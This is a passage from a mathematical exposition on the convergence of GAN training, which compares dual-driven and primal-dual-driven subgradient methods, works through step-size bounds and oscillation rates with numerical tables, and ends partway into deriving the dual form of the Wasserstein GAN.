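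The proof's condition of "sufficiently small updates" does not exclude this case. Steps along the subgradient can fail in the same way. If the step size starts at 0.1 and halves every round, the step sizes sum to 0.2. The subgradient in this example has a length of at most 1.13 on the way to the solution, so $p_g$ can travel at most 0.23, but the solution is 0.57 away.

Huang and Zhang write that GAN theory left open whether and how an initial guess can evolve towards the data distribution. Even so, the 2024 review *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* restates the proposition as a theorem in nearly its original words.

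### Step sizes that suffice

The standard convergence proof for subgradient methods, which Boyd and Mutapcic set out, follows the distance to the solution. Let $p(t)$ be the multipliers in round $t$, $s(t)$ the subgradient, $\alpha_t$ the step size and $g$ the dual function. Expanding the square and applying the definition of a subgradient gives

$$\|p(t+1)-p_d\|^2\le\|p(t)-p_d\|^2-2\alpha_t\big[g(p(t))-g(p_d)\big]+\alpha_t^2\|s(t)\|^2.$$

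The middle term pulls the multipliers towards $p_d$, and the last term is the possible overshoot. A projection does no harm, since moving to the nearest point of a convex set brings the multipliers closer to every point in the set, including $p_d$. Summing over $k$ rounds yields

$$\min_{t\le k}\,g(p(t))-g(p_d)\;\le\;\frac{R^2+G^2\sum_{t=1}^k\alpha_t^2}{2\sum_{t=1}^k\alpha_t}.$$

Here $R$ is an upper bound on the distance from the starting point to the solution, and $G$ is an upper bound on the length of every subgradient. If the multipliers always form a probability vector, the left-hand side is twice the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence reached so far.

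The right-hand side goes to zero if the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, as with $\alpha_t=0.1/\sqrt t$. Chen and colleagues also require the sum of the squared steps to be finite, as with $\alpha_t=1/t$. This stronger condition makes the multipliers themselves converge, because once they come close to $p_d$, the remaining overshoots are too small to carry them far away. They cite a 1989 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis for the proof for the dual-driven method.

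With a constant step $\alpha$, the bound levels off at $G^2\alpha/2$. If the run length $k$ is known in advance, the best step is $\alpha=(R/G)/\sqrt k$, which gives a bound of $RG/\sqrt k$. Reducing the initial uncertainty $RG$ by a factor of 1,000 then takes a million rounds.

### The unbounded slope

All of this requires a finite $G$, which the GAN's dual function does not have. The slope $\log\frac{2p_g}{p_d+p_g}$ is at most $\log 2$, but it has no lower limit. For an example with a data probability of 0.5, the slope is $-1.1$ when the generated probability is 0.1, $-5.5$ at 0.001 and $-12.4$ at one in a million. It is $-\infty$ if the generator never produces the example. With a step size of 0.1, a slope of $-12.4$ would raise the multiplier by 1.24, putting it above 1, the total probability available.

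Chen and colleagues therefore keep every $D_i$ between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ below one half. The slope then stays between $\log(2\epsilon)$ and $\log(2(1-\epsilon))$, or between $-3.91$ and $0.68$ for $\epsilon=0.01$. The restriction changes the dual function only where the optimal $D_i$ would fall outside this range, and there it replaces the curve with its tangent. The solution does not change because every $D_i$ there equals one half, which is inside the range.

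This repair gives only a weak guarantee. Each of the $n$ entries of the subgradient can be as large as 3.91, so the upper bound on $G$ grows with $\sqrt n$, and the upper bound on the number of rounds grows with $n$. For small grey images, $n$ is about $10^{1888}$. The theorem still guarantees convergence in the limit, but the bound on the number of rounds is too large to give a useful running time.

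Another option is to fix the length of each step and use only the direction of the subgradient. Boyd and Mutapcic mention that some versions of this method work without a bound on the subgradients, and *Convergence Rates for Deterministic and Stochastic Subgradient Methods Without Lipschitz Continuity* (2017) gives convergence rates for this setting. Normalising still requires a finite subgradient, and none exists where the generator gives a real example a probability of exactly zero.

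### One step on two examples

The two-example generator above shows how the method works in numbers. At $p_g=(0.9,\,0.1)$, the best discriminator outputs

$$D^*=\Big(\frac{0.5}{1.4},\ \frac{0.5}{0.6}\Big)\approx(0.357,\ 0.833).$$

The slopes $\log(2(1-D^*))$ are $0.251$ and $-1.099$. With a step size of 0.1, the multipliers become

$$0.9-0.025=0.875\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1+0.110=0.210.$$

They sum to 1.085, and Chen and colleagues' rule would continue from these values. Projecting them onto the probability vectors gives a distribution that a generator could have. The projection subtracts 0.042, half of the excess, from each entry and gives $(0.833,\,0.167)$. Dividing both entries by 1.085 would also give a probability vector, $(0.807,\,0.193)$, but it is not the nearest one, and the distance argument does not apply to it.

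| Round | Multipliers without projection | Their sum | Multipliers with projection | JSD with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.875, 0.210 | 1.085 | 0.833, 0.167 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.851, 0.262 | 1.113 | 0.787, 0.213 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.785, 0.352 | 1.136 | 0.696, 0.304 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.695, 0.422 | 1.117 | 0.612, 0.388 | 0.006 |

Without projection, the sum of the multipliers first rises, because the example the generator underweights has a much steeper slope. The sum then falls back towards one as the other example's multiplier decreases.

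The projected run converges much faster than the general bound guarantees. With $R^2=0.32$, $G=1.13$ and a step size of 0.1, the bound never guarantees a value of $2\,\mathrm{JSD}$ below 0.064, but the run is below that after four rounds. Even with the best constant step, the bound guarantees 0.01 only after about 4,100 rounds, while the run reaches it in twelve. The bound also covers functions with kinks, where a constant step keeps jumping over the minimum. Boyd and Mutapcic note that on a differentiable function, a small enough constant step converges to the optimal value.

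### Behaviour near the solution

How small is small enough follows from the slope close to $p_d$. Let $\delta(x)=p_g(x)-p_d(x)$ be the error for one example. The derivative of the slope with respect to $p_g(x)$ is

$$\frac{1}{p_g(x)}-\frac{1}{p_d(x)+p_g(x)},$$

which equals $\frac{1}{2p_d(x)}$ at $p_g(x)=p_d(x)$. Near the solution, an update without projection therefore turns the error into

$$\delta_{t+1}(x)\approx\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2p_d(x)}\Big)\,\delta_t(x).$$

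For very small steps, each error decays exponentially at rate $1/(2p_d(x))$ per unit of accumulated step size, without oscillating, because its rate of change depends only on the error itself. A constant step converges if the factor that scales the error at each step lies between $-1$ and 1, that is, if $\alpha<4p_d(x)$. The multiplier approaches its limit from one side when $\alpha$ is below $2p_d(x)$, and alternates between sides when $\alpha$ is between $2p_d(x)$ and $4p_d(x)$. Projection onto the probability vectors couples the errors by forcing them to sum to zero, but a step below four times the smallest data probability still suffices for convergence.

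Rare examples thus limit the step size for all the others. If the rarest image has a probability of 0.001, the step size must stay below 0.004. For an image with a probability of 0.5, the error then shrinks by at most 0.4 percent per round and takes about 173 rounds to halve.

If the step size is too large, the multiplier swings wildly. For example, with a data probability of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, a multiplier that starts at 0.011, almost the correct value, moves to 0.006, 0.032 and then 0. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the steep slope at zero then raises it to 0.39, after which it descends and the swings start again. Shrinking step sizes prevent this because they eventually fall below any threshold.

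For examples that never occur in the data, the slope stays at $\log 2$, so with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier falls by 0.07 per round until it reaches zero. A generator whose output is 30 percent smudges would stop producing them after five rounds.

Huang and Zhang prove a related result for samples that move while the discriminator stays optimal. In continuous time, a sample at $y$ moves with velocity $\nabla D(y)/(2(1-D(y)))$, towards points where the discriminator gives a higher probability of being real. If $p_d$ is positive everywhere and satisfies some regularity conditions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the samples' distribution and $p_d$ never rises, and their distribution converges to $p_d$.

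Huang and Zhang also show that the usual GAN update is a small step of this flow followed by one gradient step that fits the generator to the moved samples by least squares. The fit pulls the generator's output for each noise vector toward its own target, although only the overall distribution matters. They argue that this mismatch alone can make a GAN diverge.

### Whether the discriminator can reach its optimum

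Proposition 2 gives the optimal discriminator for the full distributions, but in practice the discriminator is trained on finite datasets. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that two finite samples from continuous distributions have, with probability one, no examples in common, however similar the distributions are. A discriminator that is optimal on these samples outputs 1 for every real example and 0 for every generated one. These outputs don't depend on how close $p_g$ is to $p_d$, whereas the formula $p_d/(p_d+p_g)$ would give values near one half for a good generator. Training for longer on the same data moves the discriminator towards the optimum for the finite samples.

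Current practice therefore avoids training the discriminator to its optimum. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding When to Switch*, recommend a discriminator strong enough to guide the generator but not so strong that its outputs saturate and the generator's gradients become weak or unstable. Their method uses statistical tests to decide when to switch between training the two networks. While the discriminator trains, a running test on fresh pairs of real and generated samples accumulates evidence that the two distributions differ by more than a set amount. Training switches to the generator when the evidence passes a threshold or the discriminator reaches a maximum number of updates, and a second test decides when to switch back. On synthetic distributions with several modes and on image benchmarks, the method matched or beat the best fixed ratio of discriminator to generator updates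 under several GAN losses.

One of Kim and colleagues' test statistics is directly linked to the dual function. With the optimal discriminator, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by $2\,\mathrm{JSD}$ per pair of samples, minus a constant for the tolerated difference. The dual-driven method lowers this quantity, so the test takes longer to detect a difference as the generator improves.

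### An optimal and a one-step discriminator compared

Evidence in favour of an optimal discriminator also comes from a model simple enough that one can be computed exactly. *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2017) draws the data from an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with unit variance. The generator has the same form, and only its two means can change.

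Its loss is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. For two mixtures of this kind, the set with the largest difference consists of at most two intervals. The discriminator therefore outputs 1 inside two intervals and 0 elsewhere, and its parameters are the four endpoints.

Li and colleagues compared two procedures. The optimal-discriminator procedure finds the best intervals and then moves the centres by one gradient step, as in the dual-driven method. The first-order procedure moves the interval endpoints and the centres simultaneously, each by one gradient step.

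Proposition 2 does not apply to either, since this generator cannot change its probabilities freely and the distance is not convex in the centres. Li and colleagues still prove that the optimal-discriminator procedure converges. Their theorem assumes that the true centres lie within $C$ of zero and at least $\delta$ apart, and it assumes the same of the generator's initial centres. For small enough $\delta$ and a suitable step size, the total variation distance then falls to $\delta$ or less in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\delta$ and $e^{C^2}$. The exponential term is unavoidable because bell curves that start far apart hardly overlap, so the first gradients are tiny.

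The proof relies on facts about this particular model instead of convexity. Away from the solution, the gradient has a minimum size and changes by less than half of its own length over a step, so every step makes progress. Separate arguments show that the two centres never merge and that they stay bounded. The theorem covers only a version with arbitrarily small random noise, which keeps the centres away from the few positions where the gradient does not exist.

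In the experiment, the true centres were $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Li and colleagues started the generator from a grid of positions with both centres between $-1$ and $1$, and trained it 120 times from each position with random initial intervals. Each run had 3,000 iterations with a step size of 0.3 and counted as a success if the total variation distance ended below 0.1.

With an optimal discriminator, the generator always succeeded unless its two centres started at the same point, because they then receive identical gradients and cannot separate. The first-order procedure failed in most runs. Li and colleagues also tried unrolling, in which the generator's update takes into account several future discriminator steps. Unrolling five steps raised the success rate, but many runs still failed.

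A generator with both centres at zero has lost one of the two modes, but its total variation distance from this target is only 0.058 by the usual definition, which would count as a success. The paper's written-out loss omits the factor of one half for each bell curve, which doubles the distance to 0.116 and may be why collapsed runs counted as failures.

The paper attributes many of the failures to what it calls discriminator collapse. Suppose one of the discriminator's intervals lies entirely where the generator's density is higher than the data's. The best discriminator would have its interval elsewhere, but a gradient step can only move the endpoints a little, and the best small move is to shrink the interval. The interval eventually shrinks to zero width, after which it never reopens and contributes nothing to the generator's gradient. In one example, this happened even when the discriminator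 took many steps against a fixed generator.

This complicates Chen and colleagues' correspondence between a large number of discriminator steps $k$ and the dual-driven method. If every output $D_i$ can change freely, the discriminator's problem is concave and gradient steps lead to its optimum. With four endpoints as the parameters, gradient steps can get stuck before reaching the optimum, even when $k$ is large.

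Extra discriminator steps also brought little benefit in a test on a somewhat harder target, a mixture of four Gaussians. *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent Min-Max Optimization Algorithm* (2020) trained GANs on this mixture with six discriminator steps per generator step. After 1,500 iterations, 15 percent of the runs had learned all four modes, 65 percent had learned two and 20 percent only one.

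Later work suggests that the shape of the discriminator's problem matters more than the use of gradient steps. In *GAT-GMM*, Farnia, Wang and colleagues (2020) redesigned the game for mixtures of Gaussians, using a loss based on a Wasserstein distance and a discriminator built from a quadratic function and softmax terms. They add a penalty that makes the objective concave in the discriminator's parameters, and prove that gradient descent for the generator and ascent for the discriminator then reach an approximate stationary point. For two symmetric, well-separated Gaussians, the only stationary point that keeps the components apart is the true mixture. In experiments with two Gaussians, the method performed as well as expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting such mixtures.

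## One step for each player: the primal-dual-driven method

With one discriminator step per round, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, GAN training resembles the primal-dual-driven method. In function space, one round of this method changes two numbers for each example $x_i$:

$$D_i\leftarrow P\Big[D_i+\alpha\Big(\frac{p_d(x_i)}{D_i}-\frac{p_g(x_i)}{1-D_i}\Big)\Big],\qquad p_g(x_i)\leftarrow\big[p_g(x_i)-\alpha\log(2(1-D_i))\big]_+ .$$

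Both updates use the values from the start of the round, and $P$ is the projection onto the permitted range of outputs. The generator follows the same rule as before, but the slope it uses now comes from a discriminator that may be far from its optimum. Chen and colleagues prove that $p_g$ still converges to $p_d$. Their proof has two gaps, which can be closed, but the result does not establish how long convergence takes.

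### The two theorems

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues covers concave problems with constraints in general, not only the GAN. It makes three assumptions beyond concavity:

- The objective $f_0$ is strictly concave.
- The set of saddle points is compact, which for a finite list of variables means closed and bounded.
- The subgradients stay below some fixed length throughout the run.

Under these assumptions, both the dual-driven and the primal-dual-driven method converge to a saddle point for some choice of step sizes. The proof uses the same step sizes as for the dual-driven method, whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. The guarantee applies to the last iterate and doesn't include a convergence rate.

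Theorem 2 applies this to the GAN, with a finite set of examples, discriminator outputs between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, and networks with enough capacity to change each $D_i$ and each $p_g(x_i)$ freely. If both players follow the update rules, $p_g$ converges to $p_d$.

### How the proof works

The proof follows the squared distance $V_t$ between the current pair $(D,p_g)$ and the set of saddle points. Expanding the square, as in the proof for ordinary subgradient methods, gives

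$$V_{t+1}\le V_t+2\alpha_tA_t+2\alpha_t^2M.$$

$M$ is an upper bound on the squared length of the subgradients, so the last term limits the overshoot. $A_t$ measures how well the step points towards the saddle point. Because the Lagrangian is concave in $D$ and linear in $p_g$,

$$A_t\le\big[L(D^*,p_d)-L(D^*,p_g)\big]+\big[L(D,p_d)-L(D^*,p_d)\big].$$

Both brackets are at most zero because $(D^*,p_d)$ is a saddle point. Each step therefore changes the distance by a nonpositive term plus a term whose sum over the whole run is finite, so the distance stays bounded.

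Chen and colleagues then argue by contradiction. They state that if the run eventually stayed outside some small neighbourhood of the saddle points, $A_t$ would be below some negative number $-\delta$ in every round from then on. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the squared distance would eventually become negative, which is impossible. The run must therefore enter every such neighbourhood again and again. Convergence follows as for the dual-driven method, because the remaining overshoots become negligible.

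### A standstill at one half

The number $\delta$ does not exist for the GAN. For examples that occur in the data, $D_i^*=\tfrac12$ and $\log(2(1-D_i^*))=0$, so $p_g$ drops out of $L(D^*,p_g)$ and the first bracket is zero. The second bracket equals

$$\sum_i p_d(x_i)\log\big(4D_i(1-D_i)\big),$$

which is zero when every output is one half, however wrong the generator is. This is more than a loose bound, because $A_t$ itself is also zero there. The discriminator's slope may be large, but its outputs are already at their target, and the generator's slope is zero.

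For a single example with $p_d=0.1$, $p_g=0.2$ and $D=0.5$, one round with a step size of 0.1 lowers $D$ to 0.48 and leaves $p_g$ at 0.2. The squared distance from the solution rises from 0.0100 to 0.0104. The workshop has the same problem at $x=3$, where its Lagrangian does not depend on the price.

However, the discriminator does not stay at one half while $p_g$ differs from $p_d$, since its slope there is $2(p_d-p_g)$. In the example it moves to 0.48 at once, and the generator has a slope to follow from the next round on. A proof therefore has to cover several rounds together.

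### The repair in continuous time

For continuous time, Chen and colleagues cite Feijer and Paganini (2010), *Stability of primal–dual gradient dynamics and applications to network optimization*. As the steps become infinitely small, the updates turn into a flow along which the distance to any saddle point never increases. Feijer and Paganini used a LaSalle-type invariance principle, by which a bounded path approaches a set where the flow can remain forever with that distance constant. In the GAN, a constant distance requires $D_i=\tfrac12$ on the data. The flow can remain there only if the slope $2(p_d-p_g)$ is also zero, which means $p_g=p_d$.

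Their proof of this conclusion had its own flaw. A multiplier behaves differently while the projection holds it at zero, so they described the flow as a system that switches between modes and used an invariance principle for such systems. That principle requires paths with nearby starting points to switch at nearby times. *Asymptotic convergence of constrained primal-dual dynamics* (Cherukuri, Mallada and Cortés, 2015) gives a counterexample: maximise $-(x-5)^2$ subject to $x^2\le1$, with solution $x=1$ and multiplier 4. On one path, the multiplier reaches zero for only an instant and the system never switches. On other paths, which can start arbitrarily close to the first, the multiplier reaches zero earlier, stays there for a while and then leaves, so the system switches twice.

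The paths stay close together, and only the list of switches differs. Cherukuri and colleagues therefore treated the flow as one discontinuous system and proved the same convergence with an invariance principle for such systems. They assume a strictly concave objective, functions with sufficiently regular gradients and a point that satisfies every constraint strictly. Their primal variables can take any real value, whereas a discriminator's outputs are bounded. *A Unified Analysis of Saddle Flow Dynamics* (You, Liu and Mallada, 2024) weakens the strict concavity condition and extends its results to projected flows. The Lagrangian's linearity in $p_g$ is not an obstacle either, because *Saddle-point dynamics* (2015) gives separate stability conditions for functions that are linear in one argument.

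### The repair for separate steps

A similar argument works for separate steps, provided the multipliers stay bounded. Adding up the inequality for $V_t$ over all rounds shows that

$$\sum_t\alpha_t\sum_i p_d(x_i)\big[-\log(4D_i(1-D_i))\big]$$

is finite. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so the outputs on data examples must come back close to one half again and again. They also cannot keep making excursions of a fixed size. An output moves by at most a multiple of $\alpha_t$ per round, so each excursion would add at least a fixed amount to the sum. Hence $D_i$ converges to $\tfrac12$.

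Therefore $p_g$ converges to $p_d$. Over a late stretch of rounds whose step sizes add up to 1, the generator's slope stays nearly zero, so $p_g(x_i)$ hardly changes, while $D_i$ moves by about $2(p_d(x_i)-p_g(x_i))$. Since $D_i$ converges to one half, this movement must shrink to zero, and so must the difference between $p_d(x_i)$ and $p_g(x_i)$.

For smudges, which have zero data probability, we can measure the distance to a saddle point with $D_i^*=\epsilon$. The first bracket then contributes $-p_g(x_i)\log(2(1-\epsilon))$, which is negative until the generator stops producing the smudge. The generator's convergence therefore does not require strict concavity at these examples.

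### Keeping the multipliers bounded

The other gap concerns $M$. The discriminator's slope contains the term $p_g(x_i)/(1-D_i)$, so the slope is unbounded if $p_g(x_i)$ is. To apply Theorem 1, Chen and colleagues check only the slopes of the constraint functions, which do not contain the multipliers. The proof of Theorem 1 later bounds the multipliers, but it already uses $M$ to do so.

One can escape this circle without changing the algorithm. With $D_i$ between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, the subgradient grows at most in proportion to the multipliers, and so for some constant $C$

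$$V_{t+1}\le(1+C\alpha_t^2)V_t+C\alpha_t^2.$$

The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the product of all the factors $1+C\alpha_t^2$ is finite. Hence $V_t$ and the multipliers stay bounded. Together with the argument above, this proves the conclusion of Theorem 2 for every step-size sequence that meets the two conditions.

The usual alternative is to confine the multipliers to a bounded set that contains the solution. Larsson, Patriksson and Strömberg (2003), in *On the convergence of conditional e-subgradient methods for convex programs*, note that such a set exists whenever some point satisfies every constraint strictly. In the GAN, $D_i=\tfrac14$ for all examples is such a point. The dual function is at least as large as the Lagrangian there, so

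$$g(p_g)\ge-\log4+\log1.5\,\sum_i p_g(x_i).$$

At the optimal multipliers, $g=-\log2$, and rearranging gives

$$\sum_i p_g(x_i)\le\frac{\log2}{\log1.5}\approx1.71.$$

The bound tightens as the outputs approach one half. It is 1.22 for $D_i=0.4$ and 1.02 for $D_i=0.49$, and in the limit it equals the actual sum of the optimal multipliers, which is 1.

*Distributed saddle-point subgradient algorithms* (2015) notes a drawback of this approach, which is that the bound must be known before the run. For the GAN, a bound of 1.71 holds for any data. Projecting onto the probability vectors is even simpler, and a real generator's probabilities always form such a vector anyway.

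### Constant steps and averages

Nedić and Ozdaglar also confine the multipliers to a bounded set, but their guarantee is of a different kind. They keep the step size constant and take the mean of all points visited. Let $\bar D$ and $\bar p_g$ be these averages over $k$ rounds, and let $G$ be an upper bound on the length of each player's subgradients. Each player then contributes an error of $\alpha G^2/2$ that more rounds cannot remove, as *Alternating Subgradient Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2023) also shows. Adding the estimates for the two players gives, for all permitted $D$ and $p_g$,

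$$L(D,\bar p_g)-L(\bar D,p_g)\le\frac{\|D-D(0)\|^2+\|p_g-p_g(0)\|^2}{2\alpha k}+\alpha G^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the run gets longer. A smaller step lowers the second term but makes the first one shrink more slowly. With a step proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, the bound falls at the rate $1/\sqrt k$.

What we can conclude about the generator depends on how we use this result. Theorems of this type often show that the Lagrangian at the averages is close to its value at the saddle point. In the GAN, this is almost useless for judging the generator, because the Lagrangian equals $-\log2$ at $D_i=\tfrac12$ for every generator. Nedić and Ozdaglar's stronger estimates bound how far the averaged primal variable $x$ violates the constraints and how good its objective value is. In the GAN, $x$ corresponds to the discriminator, whose solution is known in advance.

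The inequality itself is more useful. Setting $p_g=p_d$ and choosing the $D$ that maximises the left-hand side gives

$$g(\bar p_g)-g(p_d)\le\frac{n/4+\|p_d-p_g(0)\|^2}{2\alpha k}+\alpha G^2$$

for a run that starts with every output at one half. Here $g$ is the dual function for outputs between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. If $\bar p_g$ is a probability vector and its best outputs lie in this range, the left-hand side is $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_d,\bar p_g)$. The term $n/4$ makes the guaranteed running time grow with the number of possible examples, as it did for the dual-driven method.

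*Alternating Subgradient Methods* also proves that, if the subgradients are bounded and the step sizes shrink with a finite sum of squares, a weighted average of the Lagrangian's values along the run converges to its value at a saddle point. For a GAN, this again gives little information about $p_g$.

The average $\bar p_g$ is a mixture of generators, so sampling from it means storing the generator from every round and picking one at random for each new image. *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2019) contrasts this classical theory of averaged iterates with GAN practice, which uses the last iterate or an exponential average that favours recent ones. Averaging the weights of several networks is also different from mixing their outputs.

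### Swings around the solution

The difference between the last iterate and the average is easy to see for a single example. Without projection onto the probability vectors, examples do not affect each other, so one can follow each separately. The run below uses $p_d=0.1$ and a step size of 0.1. It starts from $p_g=0.2$ and, for the primal-dual-driven method, $D=0.5$.

| Round | Primal-dual-driven $D$ | Primal-dual-driven $p_g$ | Dual-driven $p_g$ |
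|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.179 | 0.118 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.123 | 0.101 |
| 12 | 0.442 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.490 | 0.036 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.539 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| 24 | 0.560 | 0.087 | 0.100 |
| 28 | 0.537 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.495 | 0.151 | 0.100 |

The dual-driven method has nearly converged after eight rounds. In the primal-dual-driven run, the discriminator's output falls because the generator makes the example too often, and the generator then makes it less often. But when $p_g$ reaches the correct value of 0.1, the output is far below one half and still pushes $p_g$ down. The generator overshoots to 0.034, the output rises above one half, and $p_g$ rises again. One full swing takes 32 rounds and reduces the error only from 0.100 to 0.051. The mean of $p_g$ over these rounds is 0.107, much closer to the solution than the last value of 0.151.

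### The local rate

To find how fast the swings die out, let $e=D-\tfrac12$ and $\delta=p_g-p_d$ be the two errors at one example, and write $p$ for $p_d(x)$. At the solution, the derivative of the discriminator's slope is $-8p$ with respect to $D$ and $-2$ with respect to $p_g$. The generator's slope, $-\log(1-2e)$, is approximately $2e$. For very small steps, the errors therefore obey

$$\dot e=-8p\,e-2\delta,\qquad\dot\delta=2e,$$

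where the dot denotes the rate of change per unit of accumulated step size. Trying solutions proportional to $e^{st}$ gives

$$s^2+8ps+4=0,\qquad s=-4p\pm2\sqrt{4p^2-1}.$$

For $p<\tfrac12$ the square root is imaginary, and the errors oscillate while their size decays at rate $4p$. The two cross terms, which are the same for every example, cause the oscillation. The curvature of the discriminator's objective damps it, and this curvature is proportional to how often the example occurs.

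The dual-driven method has the opposite dependence on $p$, with a decay rate of $1/(2p)$. The two rates are equal at $p\approx0.35$. At $p=0.01$, the dual-driven rate is 50 and the other is 0.04.

A constant step adds a further limit. One round multiplies the error by $1+\alpha s$, and for $p<\tfrac12$

$$|1+\alpha s|^2=1-8p\alpha+4\alpha^2.$$

This is below 1 only if $\alpha<2p$, half the dual-driven limit. The best step for a given example is $\alpha=p$, and even then each round multiplies the error by $\sqrt{1-4p^2}$. For $p=0.1$, this factor predicts that 52 percent of the error is left after 32 rounds, and the run in the table has 51 percent left. For $p=0.001$, halving the error takes about 347,000 rounds.

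Shrinking steps remove the stability limit but make convergence even slower. With $\alpha_t=1/t$, Theorem 2 applies and the run does converge, but the accumulated step size grows only like $\log t$, so the error eventually falls like $t^{-4p}$. For $p=0.001$, halving the error takes $2^{250}$ times as many rounds, or about $10^{75}$.

Smudges settle faster because their best multiplier is zero, and the projection stops the oscillation there. With a step size of 0.1, a generator that begins with 30 percent smudges, with a starting score of one half, stops making them after ten rounds, compared with five for the dual-driven method.

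A faster rate does not follow from standard theorems. You et al. prove exponential convergence when the function is strongly concave in one player's variables and strongly convex in the other's, but this does not cover the GAN's Lagrangian, which is linear in $p_g$. *On the Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics* (2018) treats problems closer to the GAN, with a smooth, strongly convex objective and affine constraints. If the discriminator outputs $E=\log(1-D)$, its constraint becomes affine, and its objective is strongly concave on the permitted range for every example in the data. But the degree of strong concavity is proportional to $p_d(x)$, so rare examples remain weakly damped.

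### Probability spread over many points

If $n$ examples are equally likely, each has $p=1/n$, and the damping fades as $n$ grows. In the limit, each output and its probability oscillate without damping. The best constant step for the primal-dual-driven method is $1/n$, and halving the error takes about $0.35\,n^2$ rounds. The dual-driven method can use a step of $2/n$, which removes the error in one round in the linear approximation. It slows down when some examples are much rarer than others, whereas the primal-dual-driven method is slow even when all are equally rare.

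Part of this gap disappears in the actual training loop. In the update rules above, both players move at once, but Goodfellow and colleagues update the discriminator first and then let the generator respond to the new outputs. The same linear calculation for alternating updates gives

$$|\text{factor per round}|^2=1-8p\alpha$$

while the errors oscillate. The term $4\alpha^2$, which made large steps unstable, has cancelled. The step can now be as large as $\sqrt{1+4p^2}-2p$, which is close to 1 for rare examples.

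| Method, $n$ equally likely examples | Constant step | Rounds to halve the error | For $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual-driven, simultaneous | $1/n$ | $0.35\,n^2$ | 347,000 |
| Primal-dual-driven, alternating | $1/2$ | $0.35\,n$ | 346 |
| Dual-driven | $2/n$ | 1 | 1 |

These figures apply close to the solution, and each dual-driven round also includes finding the best discriminator. Even with alternating updates, the time grows in proportion to $n$, which is far too slow for a set as large as all small grey images.

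### A faster discriminator

Giving the discriminator a step $k$ times as large as the generator's has roughly the same effect as giving it $k$ small steps per round. Cherukuri and colleagues note that their convergence proof still works when each variable moves at its own speed. The equation for the local rate becomes

$$s^2+8pk\,s+4k=0.$$

The damping is now $4pk$, and the swings stop at $k=1/(4p^2)$. For larger $k$, the rate of the slower of the two solutions approaches $-1/(2p)$, the dual-driven rate. Adding discriminator steps thus moves training smoothly from one method to the other, but rare examples need many more steps. Stopping the swings takes 25 discriminator steps at $p=0.1$ and 250,000 at $p=0.001$.

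How the discriminator computes its output matters for the same reason. If gradient steps update the raw score $a$ instead of $D=1/(1+e^{-a})$, a small change in $a$ near the solution changes $D$ by only a quarter as much. The gradient with respect to $a$ is also a quarter of the gradient with respect to $D$, so the discriminator moves as if $k=\tfrac1{16}$. Every example in the data then oscillates, and the decay rate is $p/4$ instead of $4p$.

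Another remedy, from *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets with Prediction Methods* (Yadav, Shah and colleagues, 2017), adds damping that does not depend on $p$. After the minimising player moves, the method extrapolates that change by one more step and computes the maximising player's update at the extrapolated point. It was motivated by games that are linear in each player's variables, where ordinary alternating steps circle the solution. When the method is applied to the GAN's probabilities and outputs, the squared factor per round becomes $1-8p\alpha-4\alpha^2$ while the errors oscillate. With a step size of 0.1, the error halves at least every 34 rounds, however rare the example is.

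Yadav and colleagues' general theorem is weaker than this local calculation. It bounds the error of the averaged iterates for functions that are convex in one player's variables and concave in the other's, assuming that the step sizes shrink like $1/\sqrt k$ in round $k$ and that the iterates stay within a bounded expected distance of the solution. In image experiments with neural networks, they trained a standard GAN at five learning rates, with five random seeds for each. Training collapsed in 20 of the 25 runs without the prediction step and in one of the 25 with it. The prediction step increased the time per pass through the data only from 35 to 38 seconds.

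## The Wasserstein GAN: a linear game under a Lipschitz constraint

In the original GAN, the logarithm curves the discriminator's objective, and this curvature damps the swings around the solution. The game that Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed has no logarithm. Its second network, the critic, gives each example an unbounded score $D(x)$, and the game is

$$\min_{p_g}\;\max_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\sum_i p_d(x_i)D_i-\sum_i p_g(x_i)D_i .$$

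The critic raises the scores of real examples and lowers those of generated ones. If the critic is 1-Lipschitz, its scores for two examples differ by at most the distance between them. Without this limit, the difference between real and generated scores could be arbitrarily large. The objective is linear in each player's variables, so it does not damp oscillations.

### The distance and its dual form

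The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, and let a transport plan $\gamma_{ij}\ge0$ pair an amount of data probability at $x_i$ with the same amount of generated probability at $x_j$. Then

$$W_1(p_d,p_g)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}d_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}=p_d(x_i),\quad\sum_i\gamma_{ij}=p_g(x_j).$$

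In the three-image example, the generator makes 30 percent smudges instead of none and 30 percent sevens instead of 60. Suppose that a one is at distance 1 from both a seven and a smudge, and that a seven is at distance 2 from a smudge. Turning the smudges into sevens moves 0.3 of the probability a distance of 2, for a total of $0.3\times2=0.6$, and no plan has a smaller total.

To derive the dual form, give each data constraint a multiplier $a_i$ and each generator constraint a multiplier $b_j$. These can have either sign because the constraints are equalities. The Lagrangian is

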